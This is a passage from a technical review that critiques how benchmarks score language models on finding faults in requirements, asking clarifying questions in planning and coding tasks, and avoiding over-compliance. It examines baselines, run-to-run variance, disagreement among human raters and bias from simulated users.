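Only six of the 30 concern ambiguity or incompleteness, the faults that most of the other benchmarks test. Correctness and conformance account for 19, so the overall scores depend mainly on them.

### Hits, misses and a mistake in the abstract

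Here are the results for all ten models on the 13 NASA requirements. The audit's text gives no false alarm rate for two of the models.

| Model | Released | Median hit rate | Range over 100 runs | Median false alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0% | 0–7% | 15% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 47% | 20–63% | 24% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 27% | 13–67% | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 40% | 17–57% | 26% |
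| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 30% | 13–63% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 3% | 3% | about 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 10% | 7–17% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 33% | 13–50% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 13% | 7–20% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 27% | 17–43% | 20% |

The audit's abstract reports that the best Anthropic model found a median of 47% of the faults with a false alarm rate of 11%. In the body, the 47% belongs to GPT-5 and the 11% to Claude Opus 4.7, so the abstract combines results from two models. The accuracy figures support the body. If Opus 4.7 found 10 of the 30 faults (33%) and raised about 10 false alarms, it would be right on 87 of the 117 cells, or 74%, which is the median accuracy that the audit reports. If it had found 14 faults, its accuracy would have been about 78%.

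Opus 4.7 found between 4 and 15 of the 30 faults across runs with the same requirements and prompt, and GPT-5 found between 6 and 19. An engineer who runs a model only once cannot tell whether it was a good run.

Opus 4.7 flagged as ambiguous between one and three of the four ambiguous requirements, and between one and seven of the nine clear ones. In a typical run, it flagged half of the ambiguous requirements and a third of the clear ones. This is weak evidence that it can tell them apart. With only four ambiguous requirements, one more hit or miss changes the hit rate by 25 percentage points.

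The evaluators found only one unnecessary requirement, and Opus 4.7 missed it in all 100 runs. The audit treats this as its most extreme failure and warns engineers about relying on models to find unnecessary requirements, but the result shows only that the model's judgement consistently differed from the evaluators' on one requirement. The failure on correctness is better supported, because Opus 4.7 missed at least eight of nine faults in every run.

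### How a silent model scores 74%

Accuracy is the share of all cells, faulty or sound, that a model gets right. Since 87 of the 117 cells are sound, a model that leaves every cell blank scores 74%. This is the majority-answer baseline, the score for always giving the most common answer.

Each fault that a model finds adds one correct cell to this baseline, and each false alarm removes one:

Accuracy = (87 + hits − false alarms) / 117

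A model therefore achieves higher accuracy than one that reports nothing only if more than half of its reports are real faults. Opus 4.7 had the highest median accuracy of the models whose figures the audit states, but its median precision was 48%, and in a typical run it only matched the accuracy of reporting nothing. GPT-5 found more faults, but its accuracy was 68% because it also raised about 21 false alarms. The team recognised this problem with accuracy and relied mainly on precision and F1 instead.

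A model that follows the prompt must mark every requirement, using "no issues" for those without faults. The scoring treats "no issues" as another kind of fault. Because the evaluators found at least one fault in each of the 13 requirements, every "no issues" mark counts as a false alarm.

A model that called every requirement sound would therefore score 13 false alarms, a false alarm rate of 15% and an accuracy of 63%. GPT-4o's median scores match these exactly, with a hit rate of 0%. It probably called all 13 requirements sound in a typical run, so its "false alarms" weren't complaints. Claude Opus 4.1's figures are consistent with one correct report and 12 "no issues" marks. Its published precision is 8%, although its only complaint was apparently right.

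This scoring also counts the same oversight twice, as a miss and as a false alarm. The "unsure" category instead makes Opus 4.7's false alarm rate look lower, because it adds 13 sound cells that the model never marked. Without the two extra categories, that rate would be about 15% instead of 11%, and a model that marked nothing would have an accuracy of 67%.

The main set also contained no sound requirements. The sound cells show whether a model reports the wrong kind of fault in a faulty requirement, but not how often it would report a fault in a sound one.

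### What 100 runs can and can't show

Opus 4.7's 33% and GPT-5's 47% differ by four cells, 10 against 14. A single difference of opinion, for example about what counts as conforming to a style guide, could account for all four.

Running each model 100 times doesn't solve this. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) distinguishes two sources of uncertainty in a test score: the randomness in a model's answers to a given question, and the choice of questions. Repeated runs reduce only the first. After 100 runs, we can be fairly confident that GPT-5 agrees with the evaluators more often than Opus 4.7 does on the 30 faults in this set, but we know much less about how the two models would compare on 13 different requirements.

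A formula from survey research shows how little the extra runs add. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, uses it to argue against counting repeated answers as independent evidence. If *n* is the number of answers per question and *ρ* measures how similar the answers to one question are (0 for unrelated, 1 for identical), then:

Design effect = 1 + *ρ*(*n* − 1)

Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the number of independent answers that would be equally informative. A model gives 3,000 answers about the 30 faults over 100 runs. If *ρ* is 0.5, the design effect is 50.5 and the 3,000 answers are equivalent to about 59 independent ones. A thousand runs would raise this only to 60. For the necessity fault, all 100 answers were the same, so together they are only as informative as one independent answer.

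Even 30 overstates the number of separate faults, because several of them are in the same sentence. A single underlying problem may make a requirement ambiguous, incomplete and nonconforming. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* found that accounting for such related questions can more than triple the standard error, a measure of a score's uncertainty. The usual correction works poorly when there are few groups of related questions. *GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50 groups, and the audit has 13.

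If all 30 cells were independent, the 95% margin of error on one run's score of 33% would be about 17 percentage points. A comparison of two models can be more precise because both answer the same questions, but that requires each model's answer for every cell, and the audit reports only overall rates.

### Progress between releases

The audit concludes that newer models can't be assumed to be better. For Anthropic, part of the evidence is that Opus 4.5 scored 10%, below the older Sonnet 4.5 at 13%. But the two belong to different product lines, Sonnet is the smaller model, and the difference is one cell. Within each line, every newer release found more faults, with Opus rising from 3% to 10% to 33% and Sonnet from 13% to 27%.

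The students' requirements show the same order. Sonnet 4.6 did better on them than the later Opus 4.7 (40% against 35%), but each improved on the earlier models in its own line.

OpenAI's results are more uneven. GPT-5 had a higher hit rate than GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on both sets, which is fair evidence that later releases weren't better at this task. GPT-5.4 led GPT-5.5 by 40% to 30% on the NASA requirements but trailed it by 42% to 53% on the students' requirements.

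Every model had higher precision and F1 on the second set. The team suggests that the students' faults were easier to see, but they were also much more common. GPT-5's hit rate, false alarm rate and accuracy on that set imply that about 58% of the cells were faulty, compared with 26% in the main set. Even random guessing would therefore be more than twice as precise on the second set as on the main one.

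GPT-5's precision rose from 39% to 97%. If its hit rate and false alarm rate had stayed the same, the higher share of faults would have raised its precision to about 73%. The rest of the increase reflects better performance, since its false alarm rate fell from 24% to 3%. The higher share of faults also explains why accuracy fell for six of the ten models, because missing faults lowers accuracy more when there are more of them.

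In October, Shefa and colleagues tested two newer models on the same 13 requirements, in a similar set-up without the "unsure" category. Claude Opus 5 found 63% of the faults and GPT-5.6 Sol found 65%, well above all the earlier models. Their false alarm rates were also high, at 26% and 34%, so the models could rank differently by sensitivity than by hits.

### Would other experts agree?

All these scores depend on the three evaluators being right. They judged the requirements independently before agreeing on the final answers, which is good practice, but the audit doesn't report how often they agreed at first. The scores therefore give a fault that all three found independently the same weight as one that two of them accepted only after discussion.

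Experienced engineers can disagree a lot about whether a requirement has a problem. In *AI-Assisted Requirements Engineering* (Levy, Winokur and colleagues, 2026), 19 or 20 systems engineers judged each of 20 requirements for a system that tracks surgical instruments. The share who found a problem ranged from 10% to 84% depending on the requirement, and was between 40% and 60% for six of them. Levy and colleagues chose requirements on which AI models disagreed, so these were probably harder to judge than most.

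With this much disagreement, two panels of three engineers can easily reach different verdicts. If 60% of engineers consider a requirement faulty, a randomly chosen panel of three will judge it sound by majority vote 35% of the time.

Disagreement among engineers also limits how well any model can score. A model that gives one verdict per requirement does best by matching the majority each time. On Levy and colleagues' published counts, such a model would agree with only 69% of the individual judgements. Yet they report that Claude Sonnet 3.5 matched individual engineers 85% of the time, which is impossible on those counts. The 85% may be its agreement with the majority verdict, since matching 17 out of 20 verdicts would give 85%.

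A model's false alarm may therefore rest on a defensible reading that the panel rejected or didn't consider. This is especially likely for ambiguity, because the INCOSE definition requires a single interpretation for "all intended audiences", and three people from one research team can't represent every audience.

Lubos, Felfernig and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging LLMs for the Quality Assurance of Software Requirements*, observed people changing their minds about such cases. Participants with a software background and Llama 2, now a very old model, each judged ten requirements for a stopwatch app against nine criteria. Measured against the participants' first judgements, 25 of the model's reports were false alarms. Measured against their judgements after reading the model's explanations, only 5 were. The model may have identified real faults that the participants had missed, or its explanations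 may have convinced them of faults that weren't there. The experiment can't show which happened, because nobody else judged the disputed requirements.

The results also depend on how each study settled disagreements. Lubos and colleagues counted a requirement as faulty if its reviewers reached no majority, reasoning that a requirement reviewers disagree about needs another look. The audit's evaluators had to agree on an answer. A requirement with the same initial split could therefore be counted as faulty in one study and sound in the other.

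*A Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Detecting and Resolving Pragmatic Ambiguities* (Nair and Anish, 2026) describes its answer key in more detail. Two transport experts from outside the research team labelled 288 requirements for ambiguities that depend on the reader's background, such as the meaning of "real-time". They agreed closely (kappa 0.89), and a third expert settled the remaining disputes. But the first two experts also saw the same interpretations written by GPT-4, which may have made them agree more often, even though they were told to rely mainly on their own judgement.

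Another weakness is that the audit relies on correctness and conformance. Levy and colleagues left out both criteria because correctness depends on domain knowledge and conformance depends on an organisation's own style rules. The audit did give the models a description of the project, which helps with correctness. But for conformance, the models had to judge whether a requirement follows "an approved standard pattern and style guide", which the prompt doesn't name. Ten of the 30 faults are violations of this guide.

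Many of the faults may also have had little practical effect. According to Shefa and colleagues, competition entrants built working devices from the original requirements, and NASA experts verified them. The evaluators still judged that nine of the 13 requirements didn't accurately represent the underlying need. These could be real faults, since good engineers often work around poor instructions, but failing to detect one may do less harm than the audit suggests.

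To judge whether 33% is a poor score, we need to know how another engineer would score on the same test. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to make this comparison for AI judges of software. The method holds out one human rater at a time, compares that person's ratings with the combined ratings of the others, and scores the model in the same way. On three collections of ratings, the best models from the original studies agreed with the panels less than the held-out humans did. The method needs at least four raters to work well, so the audit would have to recruit more engineers. The student reviewers in Kamsties and colleagues' experiments found only 18% to 25% of ambiguities, so an untrained or hurried engineer might not do better than 33%.

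Reporting the disputed cells separately would also help. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) did this for 13 models that labelled texts. In the studies where the human labellers were most consistent, the models' agreement with a held-out human averaged about 0.89 on clear texts but 0.66 on texts that divided people. If Opus 4.7's misses were mostly in cells that had divided the three evaluators, they would be weaker evidence about its ability than if all three had seen the fault at once. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that, in the extreme case, labels can vary so much that a test can't distinguish an expert from someone answering at random.

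### One prompt, with and without the experts' rules

Each model in the audit received a single prompt with a short definition of each category, the project description and an instruction to be "CRITICAL and THOROUGH". The team chose a plain prompt to measure how the models perform without special preparation. A different wording might change the scores and the ranking, as with the coding benchmarks.

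Shefa and colleagues later showed how much the instructions matter. One of them combined the evaluators' reasoning about the requirements with published guidance to write general rules for each criterion. They then ran three models 100 times with the original definitions and 100 times with the rules added.

| Model | Hit rate, definitions only | Hit rate, rules added | False alarm rate, definitions only | False alarm rate, rules added |
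| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 83% | 26% | 11% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65% | 90% | 34% | 41% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 17% | 57% | 32% | 20% |

The two stronger models changed most on the criteria that Opus 4.7 had failed. With definitions alone, Claude Opus 5 typically missed eight of the nine correctness faults, and with the rules it typically missed none. Both models also found the one necessity fault in every run, but GPT-5.6 Sol typically called eight of the 12 necessary requirements unnecessary.

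This suggests that many of the original misses occurred because the models interpreted the criteria differently from the evaluators, not because they couldn't detect what was in the text. But the rules came from judging the same 13 requirements later used to test the models. They don't mention the robotic arm, but they may still favour the kinds of fault that this panel found in this set. Shefa and colleagues acknowledge that they tested whether a model can reproduce the panel's judgements once given the panel's interpretation. Testing the rules on new requirements judged by different experts would show whether they help more generally.

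### Temperature and other settings

The team set temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, to 0.7 for models that accept the setting and left the others, including Claude Opus 4.7, at their defaults. A difference between two models could therefore come partly from their temperature settings. It could also come partly from how much each model reasons before it answers, which the audit doesn't report.

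To check whether temperature mattered, the team ran GPT-5.4 on the NASA requirements 100 times at each of five temperatures.

| Temperature | Median hit rate | Range over 100 runs | Median false alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0 | 35% | 20–50% | 24% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 20–53% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 17–43% | 22% |
| 0.7 | 37% | 20–50% | 22% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 20–50% | 22% |

The hit rates differ by at most eight points, or between two and three cells, and they neither rise nor fall steadily with temperature. The answers were still inconsistent at temperature zero, where the hit rate ranged from 20% to 50%. Temperature seems to matter little for GPT-5.4. The test can't show whether the same is true of the other models, or what the models without a temperature setting would have done at 0.7.

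The runs at 0.7 also happened to repeat part of the main experiment, which provides a check on its results. The main experiment had already run GPT-5.4 100 times at that temperature on the same requirements. The median hit rate was 40% the first time and 37% the second, a difference of about one cell. The false alarm rate was 26% the first time and 22% the second, so it varied more between two supposedly identical batches than across the five temperatures.

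## Ask2Decide and SWE-Clar: agents that must question a client

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much each missing fact matters, whereas the audit of engineering requirements counted every fault equally, however minor. The paper's benchmark, Ask2Decide, came out in November and has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles or assigning nurses. The agent gets a short request and incomplete records, and an operator holds the facts missing from both.

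### Facts that change the best plan

In one task, the agent plans door-to-door rides with two vehicles. According to the records, vehicle 1 must be back at the depot by 11:40, but the operator knows that today it must be back by 10:00. The operator also knows that vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40. The two facts sound equally important, but only the one about vehicle 1 changes the best plan. Tang and colleagues call the fact about vehicle 2 a twin.

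A solver works out which facts matter. A plan's loss is 1 if nobody could carry it out. Otherwise, it is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best possible one, up to a maximum of 1. The value of knowing a fact is its regret:

Regret = the minimum, over all plans, of max(loss if the fact doesn't hold, loss if it does)

This is the most an agent can still lose if it chooses the safest plan without knowing the fact. If the regret is 0, the same plan is best either way, so the agent has no reason to ask.

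A fact can lower the best possible profit and still have a regret of 0 if it doesn't change the best decision. In a candy-blending task, the true price of glucose syrup lowers that profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but leaves the best blend unchanged. The true price of maltose does change the best blend, and its regret is 0.093.

Regret also depends on what else the agent knows. The deadline for vehicle 1 has a regret of 0.353 for an agent that knows only the records, but 0.007 for one that knows all the other hidden facts. A 25-minute limit on rides has a regret of 0 for the first agent and 0.141 for the second. Tang and colleagues count a fact as relevant if either regret is above 0.

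The agent can ask questions before it submits a plan, and the operator can send up to 15 messages. The operator answers only questions about specific objects, such as "When does vehicle 1 have to be back?", and not general ones such as "any other constraints?". If the operator rejects the plan, the agent can revise it twice. The main score uses the first plan, because the agent learns from a rejection that it has missed something.

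### First plans with and without the missing facts

When four models received all the facts at the start, 5–28% of their first plans were infeasible, compared with 58–98% when they had to ask for the facts.

| Model | Questions per task | Infeasible first plans | Loss, first plan | Loss, final plan | Relevant facts learned | Twins learned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.42 | 52% | 41% |
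| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.45 | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.45 | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.62 | 3% | 0% |

A task has about three relevant facts on average, and missing one can ruin the plan, so learning half of them often isn't enough.

The three models that asked regularly learned 39–52% of the relevant facts and 32–41% of the twins. This small preference for relevant facts disappeared on 17 larger tasks, where GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task and learned 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the twins.

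Tang and colleagues conclude that models are bad at working out which facts matter. That may be right, but an agent often can't tell a relevant fact from its irrelevant twin before it asks. Vehicle 2's deadline is irrelevant because it happens to be 10:40, but an earlier one might have changed the plan, so a careful planner could reasonably ask about both vehicles. Tang and colleagues suggest comparing the models with an agent that chooses its questions by regret, but they haven't tested one, so we don't know how large a gap a good questioner would achieve.

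The rule against open questions also makes the tasks harder than real work. If asked whether anything is different today, a dispatcher would probably mention vehicle 1. In Ask2Decide, a question can cover at most three objects, so 15 replies can cover at most 45 objects. Some of the larger tasks involve many flights, ships or work orders.

### How people answer

Most benchmarks of this kind use a simulated user, a language model that plays the person with the missing information. To see how real people would answer, Tang and colleagues had 19 participants play the operator in 79 sessions on 22 of the tasks, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the agent. The participants weren't experts in these fields, so they received notes with the hidden facts and could see whether each plan would work.

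People and an uncalibrated simulated user differed most in how they responded to a wrong plan. People often said only that the plan was wrong, and 43% of their replies omitted the fact needed to correct it. The simulated user, which had the same notes and a single prompt containing the rules, omitted that fact in 7% of its replies. An agent that never asked about vehicle 1 would therefore usually learn the deadline when the simulated user rejected its plan.

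This can inflate final scores, especially when a model has asked too little, and can hide differences between models. Even with a more realistic simulated user, rejections cut the loss of GLM-5.3 Flash, which asked almost nothing, from 0.98 to 0.62. The other three models started with losses between 0.60 and 0.82 but finished within 0.03 of each other.

In the human sessions, the inflation was small. The final plan was infeasible in 6 of the 79 sessions with people and 4 of the 66 runs with the uncalibrated simulated user. First plans were infeasible more often with the simulated user (48.5%) than with people (32.9%). The simulation made it easier to recover from a bad first plan without making the whole test easier.

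Tang and colleagues then used the human replies to calibrate a new simulated operator, CalOp, which they used for the results in the table. It writes each reply in three steps:

1. A program chooses how to react and how long the reply should be, at rates taken from the human sessions.
2. A language model selects the notes that answer the question.
3. The model writes the reply, using real replies from other tasks as examples of style.

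CalOp omitted the correcting fact in 48% of its replies to wrong plans. Across 11 measures, such as length and the number of facts disclosed, its average distance from the human replies was about half that of the uncalibrated user (0.213 against 0.395). But this comparison included replies from the people whose behaviour set CalOp's rates, so CalOp may match new people less well.

A more serious problem is that the comparison with human sessions covers only final plans, while the benchmark's main score uses first plans. First plans were infeasible less often with people than with the uncalibrated user, but slightly more often with CalOp (16 of 24 tasks against 14). The tasks and solver settings differed slightly, so this is only weak evidence, but the 58–98% range may overstate how often first plans would fail with real people.

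### Simulated customers

Larger studies of customer service also found that simulated users can change an agent's score. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play customers in τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles airline and retail requests. The same agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. Most of the general-purpose models that played customers made the test easier than people did.

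One reason is that simulated customers tended to give more details at once than people did. A simulated customer might open with a name, an email address and an order number, while a person would just ask for help with a return. The test then can't show whether the agent would have asked for the order number. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic customers, and a prompt based on the study's findings made GPT-5 mini less realistic overall.

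Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that simulated users can both understate and overstate how often an agent succeeds with people. On retail tasks where their agent had always failed with a simulated user, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the United States. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with a simulated user, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. Chance may explain part of this. If a task is chosen because the agent failed it in all five runs, the agent will probably do a little better in later runs, even with the same simulated user.

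Replacing only the model that played the user raised the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%, so scores from different simulated users are not comparable. With real users, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, so a simulation calibrated on one group may be wrong for another.

### SWE-Clar: checking the client's replies

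A simulated client can also give wrong answers. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, try to prevent this by having another model check each reply. Their benchmark, published in October, has 100 tasks based on real software jobs from the freelance platform Upwork, each of which paid at least $4,000. Each task runs as follows:

1. The coding agent receives an incomplete request and some project files, and asks a client agent as many questions as it likes.
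2. The client agent, which has the full requirements, drafts a reply. A supervisor agent checks that the draft is accurate, answers the question and doesn't reveal unrelated requirements.
3. When the coding agent stops asking, the system saves the conversation and starts two separate runs from it.
4. In one run, the agent builds the software, which must pass every acceptance test. In the other, it answers about five questions on the requirements, and a judge model scores each answer as correct (1), partial (0.5) or incorrect (0).

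The supervisor asked for changes to 561 of 4,418 replies. In 46% of those cases, a wrong draft became a correct reply, and in 2.9%, a correct draft became a wrong one. Without this check, the client would have answered at least one question in 17 wrongly, and the resulting errors might have been attributed to the coding agent. The same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, played the client, the supervisor and the judge, so it may have missed some of its own mistakes.

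The two runs are separate because the test questions could give away requirements. An agent that sees a question about which cancellations qualify for a refund learns that the software needs a refund rule. If it saw this question before writing the code, the test would improve the software being evaluated.

| Model | Software passes all tests | Understanding of requirements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 87.5% |
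| Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 84.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 78.1% |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 55% | 81.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 76.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 49% | 76.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 71.8% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39% | 73.2% |

GPT-6 Astra came first on both scores, but its lead in software is well within the margin of error. It extracted the requirements from the original client conversations and helped write the questions and tests. This may have given it an advantage, as may happen when a model searches for contradictions it planted itself.

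Across the nine models, the scores for understanding and software tend to rise together (a correlation of 0.89), but they aren't interchangeable. GPT-5.6 Luna has the lowest score for understanding, yet its software passed on ten more tasks than GLM-5.3 Flash's. For 6% to 8% of the requirements, depending on the model, the agent gave a correct answer but its software failed the matching tests. In one case, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly explained that malformed data should cause an error, but its program turned the data into a valid empty list and reported no error. The software score alone would not show whether the agent had misunderstood the client or made a programming mistake.

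Li and colleagues also varied how much information two of the models could get:

| Model and score | No client | Client answers questions | Full requirements at the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, software | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, understanding | 41% | 72% | 93% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, software | 5% | 39% | 71% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, understanding | 35% | 73% | 96% |

Asking questions made a large difference, but both models would have delivered much more working software if they had found out all the requirements. Even without a client (the first column), the models could work out over a third of the answers from the request and the project files, so an understanding score of 72% includes answers that a model could have worked out without asking.

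The agents also stopped asking too early. Their instructions told them to clarify important details, and nothing limited the number of questions, but on average the client had fully disclosed only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements by the end. Letting the two models keep asking while they wrote code lowered their software scores, from 49% to 26% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 39% to 13% for GLM-5.3 Flash. Li and colleagues suggest that the models may have confused their earlier assumptions with the client's later answers.

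### HiL-Bench: a cost for silence and for needless questions

SWE-Clar has no penalty for needless questions, so an agent could ask 200 of them and still get full marks. *ClarEval* by Li, Wu and Chang (2026) penalises slow questioning on short coding tasks, and *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) penalises irrelevant questions in longer work.

HiL-Bench has 300 software and database tasks, each with three to five "blockers", which are missing, ambiguous or contradictory pieces of information that the agent needs to finish the task. One task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Agents often have to start work before they can notice a blocker. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the blockers when it could inspect the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description.

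The agent can put questions to a simulated human. If a question targets a blocker, it gets the stored answer, and otherwise it gets the reply "irrelevant question". The score, Ask-F1, is an F1 score in which precision is the share of questions that are relevant and recall is the share of blockers resolved:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here is how it works on a task with five blockers:

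| Behaviour | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asks nothing and guesses | – | 0% | 0% |
| Asks one relevant question | 100% | 20% | 33% |
| Asks 50 questions and resolves four blockers | 8% | 80% | 14.5% |
| Asks five relevant questions, one per blocker | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Silent guessing and constant questioning both score badly. But if each relevant question resolves a different blocker, the formula can also be written as:

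Ask-F1 = 2 × resolved / (2 × resolved + irrelevant questions + missed blockers)

The score therefore penalizes an irrelevant question exactly as much as a missed blocker. This is odd for HiL-Bench, where missing one blocker is meant to make the whole task fail, while an irrelevant question might take a person a minute to answer. The right weighting depends on the work, and a fairer score would let the user set it.

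This affects the ranking. The table combines both kinds of task and counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. All ten models are from early 2026 or before.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 53% | 53% | 53% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40% | 49% | 44% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 48% | 43% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36% | 50% | 42% | 27% |
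| Kimi K2.6 | 62% | 29% | 40% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 25% | 34% | 9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 23% | 42% | 30% | 21% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 56% | 18% | 28% | 4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 19% | 28% | 23% | 8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41% | 12% | 19% | 7% |

GPT-5.4 had a higher Ask-F1 than GLM-5.1 because it asked fewer irrelevant questions, but GLM-5.1 resolved more blockers and solved over twice as many tasks.

When given all the information, the four models in the main comparison solved 86–91% of the database tasks and 67–85% of the software tasks. So most of their failures on tasks with blockers came from not getting the information, though the simulated human's strictness may have contributed. It rejects broad questions and never resolves more than one blocker at a time. In a validation test, it recognised 91% of valid questions. If that rate applied to every question independently, an agent that asked a valid question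 about each of four blockers would have a 31% chance of having at least one rejected, though it could rephrase and try again.

HiL-Bench also has no clear controls for questioning, so it can't show how often an agent would interrupt a user whose request was fine.

Trinh and colleagues used a related reward to train Qwen3 32B, a small open model. A relevant question earned 0.3 points, an irrelevant or repeated one lost 0.1, and the model received a bonus at the end for the share of blockers it found. Even without the bonus, a question raised the expected reward if it had more than a 25% chance of being relevant. Precision and recall both improved on new tasks, and training on database tasks also helped with software tasks. This suggests the model learned something general about when to ask, at least within the benchmark's rules.

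### What real bug reports leave out

Researchers chose the gaps in all these benchmarks. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) instead started with natural gaps in SWE-bench, a collection of real problem reports from open-source software projects. Experts had already marked many of the reports as unclear and explained why. Vijayvargiya and colleagues sorted the information missing from 112 of the least clear reports into six categories.

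To estimate which categories matter, they had GPT-5 remove information from other SWE-bench reports and gave 700 of the shortened versions to a coding agent. The agent's success rate fell from 43.8% with the full reports to 23.7%. They then trained simple statistical models to predict success from which categories each report still contained, and measured how much each category influenced the predictions.

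| Missing information | Share of the 112 reports | Share of total influence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What went wrong, such as the error message | 65% or 33% | 34% |
| How to implement the fix | 37% | 18% |
| Software versions and settings | 3% | 16% |
| Steps to reproduce the problem | 12% | 14% |
| What should happen instead | 33% or 65% | 11% |
| Outside references, such as linked documents | 15% | 7% |

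Two of the frequencies are uncertain because the paper contradicts itself. Its table lists error information as missing from 65% of the reports and expected behaviour from 33%, but its text reverses the two figures. Vijayvargiya and colleagues argue that the most commonly missing information isn't the most useful, but if the table is right, error information is both. The ranking by influence is also only a trend, since the margins of error overlap.

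An error message probably helps a coding agent because it often points to the file or line that failed. Expected behaviour may matter less because an agent can often infer it from the code. But this ranking comes from one agent fixing bugs in existing software. Expected behaviour could matter much more for a new program, where there is no code to infer it from.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues used the ranking to train a small model, CLARITI, to ask more useful questions. They tested it on 250 shortened reports, with GPT-5 answering from the full versions:

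| Who asked the questions | Questions per report | Questions about the error | Reports solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 0 | – | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 10.2% | 35.6% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 26.4% | 36.8% |
| Nobody, full report supplied | 0 | – | 41.6% |

CLARITI's lead over GPT-5 is only three reports, but it needed about two fewer questions per report. Training it without the reward for answerable questions lowered its success rate to 24.4%, barely better than asking no questions.

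However, a question counts as "answerable" only if the full report contains the answer. Someone who reports a bug can usually look up their Python version, even if they didn't mention it, but the simulated user can't. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that real users may know more or less than their reports contain. A model trained this way may therefore learn to avoid some questions that a real person could easily answer.

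## The over-compliance study: a model difference created by the test session

In a test made of unrelated prompts, earlier prompts shouldn't affect later replies, unlike in the agent benchmarks, where everything the client has said so far should influence what the agent does next. But if the tester sends all the prompts in a single conversation, each reply can still affect the ones that follow. *A Cross-Model Study of Over-Compliance in Large Language Models* (Gupta, 2026) found a striking difference between models that turned out to have this cause.

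Gupta tested four models, one each from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, on 400 prompts that were underspecified, ambiguous, contradictory or nonsensical. Each model answered every prompt once under each of two system prompts (standing instructions that come before the user's message), for a total of 3,200 responses. One of the system prompts told the model to clarify.

### Answers, questions and refusals

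Gupta defines over-compliance as giving substantive content when a prompt calls for clarification, refusal or deferral. A rule-based program assigned each response to one of nine categories and calculated two scores from these categories. The Over-Compliance Rate measures how often a model answers when it shouldn't, and the Terminal Refusal Rate measures how often it declines and ends the exchange.

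The categories separate terminal refusals from refusals that ask for clarification. Suppose someone asks for the time difference between London and Portland without saying whether they mean the one in Oregon or the one in Maine. If the model replies "I can't answer that", the user has to work out what was wrong, whereas after "I can't answer that until I know which Portland you mean", they only have to name the state. Neither reply is over-compliant, so the Over-Compliance Rate doesn't distinguish them, and a model could get a perfect 0% by refusing everything.

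Over-compliance itself can have a broad or a strict definition. Here is one way to draw the two lines for the Portland question:

| Reply | Over-compliant (broad) | Over-compliant (strict) | Terminal refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eight hours | Yes | Yes | No |
| Eight hours, assuming Oregon | Yes | No | No |
| Eight hours for Oregon, five for Maine | Yes | No | No |
| Which Portland? | No | No | No |
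| I can't answer that | No | No | Yes |

Gupta's definition is broad as worded, since an answer that states its assumption and proceeds still counts as substantive content. A revised analysis in the same paper reports over-compliance under both a broad and a strict definition.

Giving both times is arguably the best reply in the table, but the broad definition counts it as a failure. That definition makes more sense when the model takes actions as well as answering questions. If a user has two contacts called Sam and asks an assistant to send Sam £500, a note about which Sam it assumed comes too late. The choice of definition can also change a ranking, since a model that always states its assumptions and one that never does could tie under the broad definition but score very differently under the strict one.

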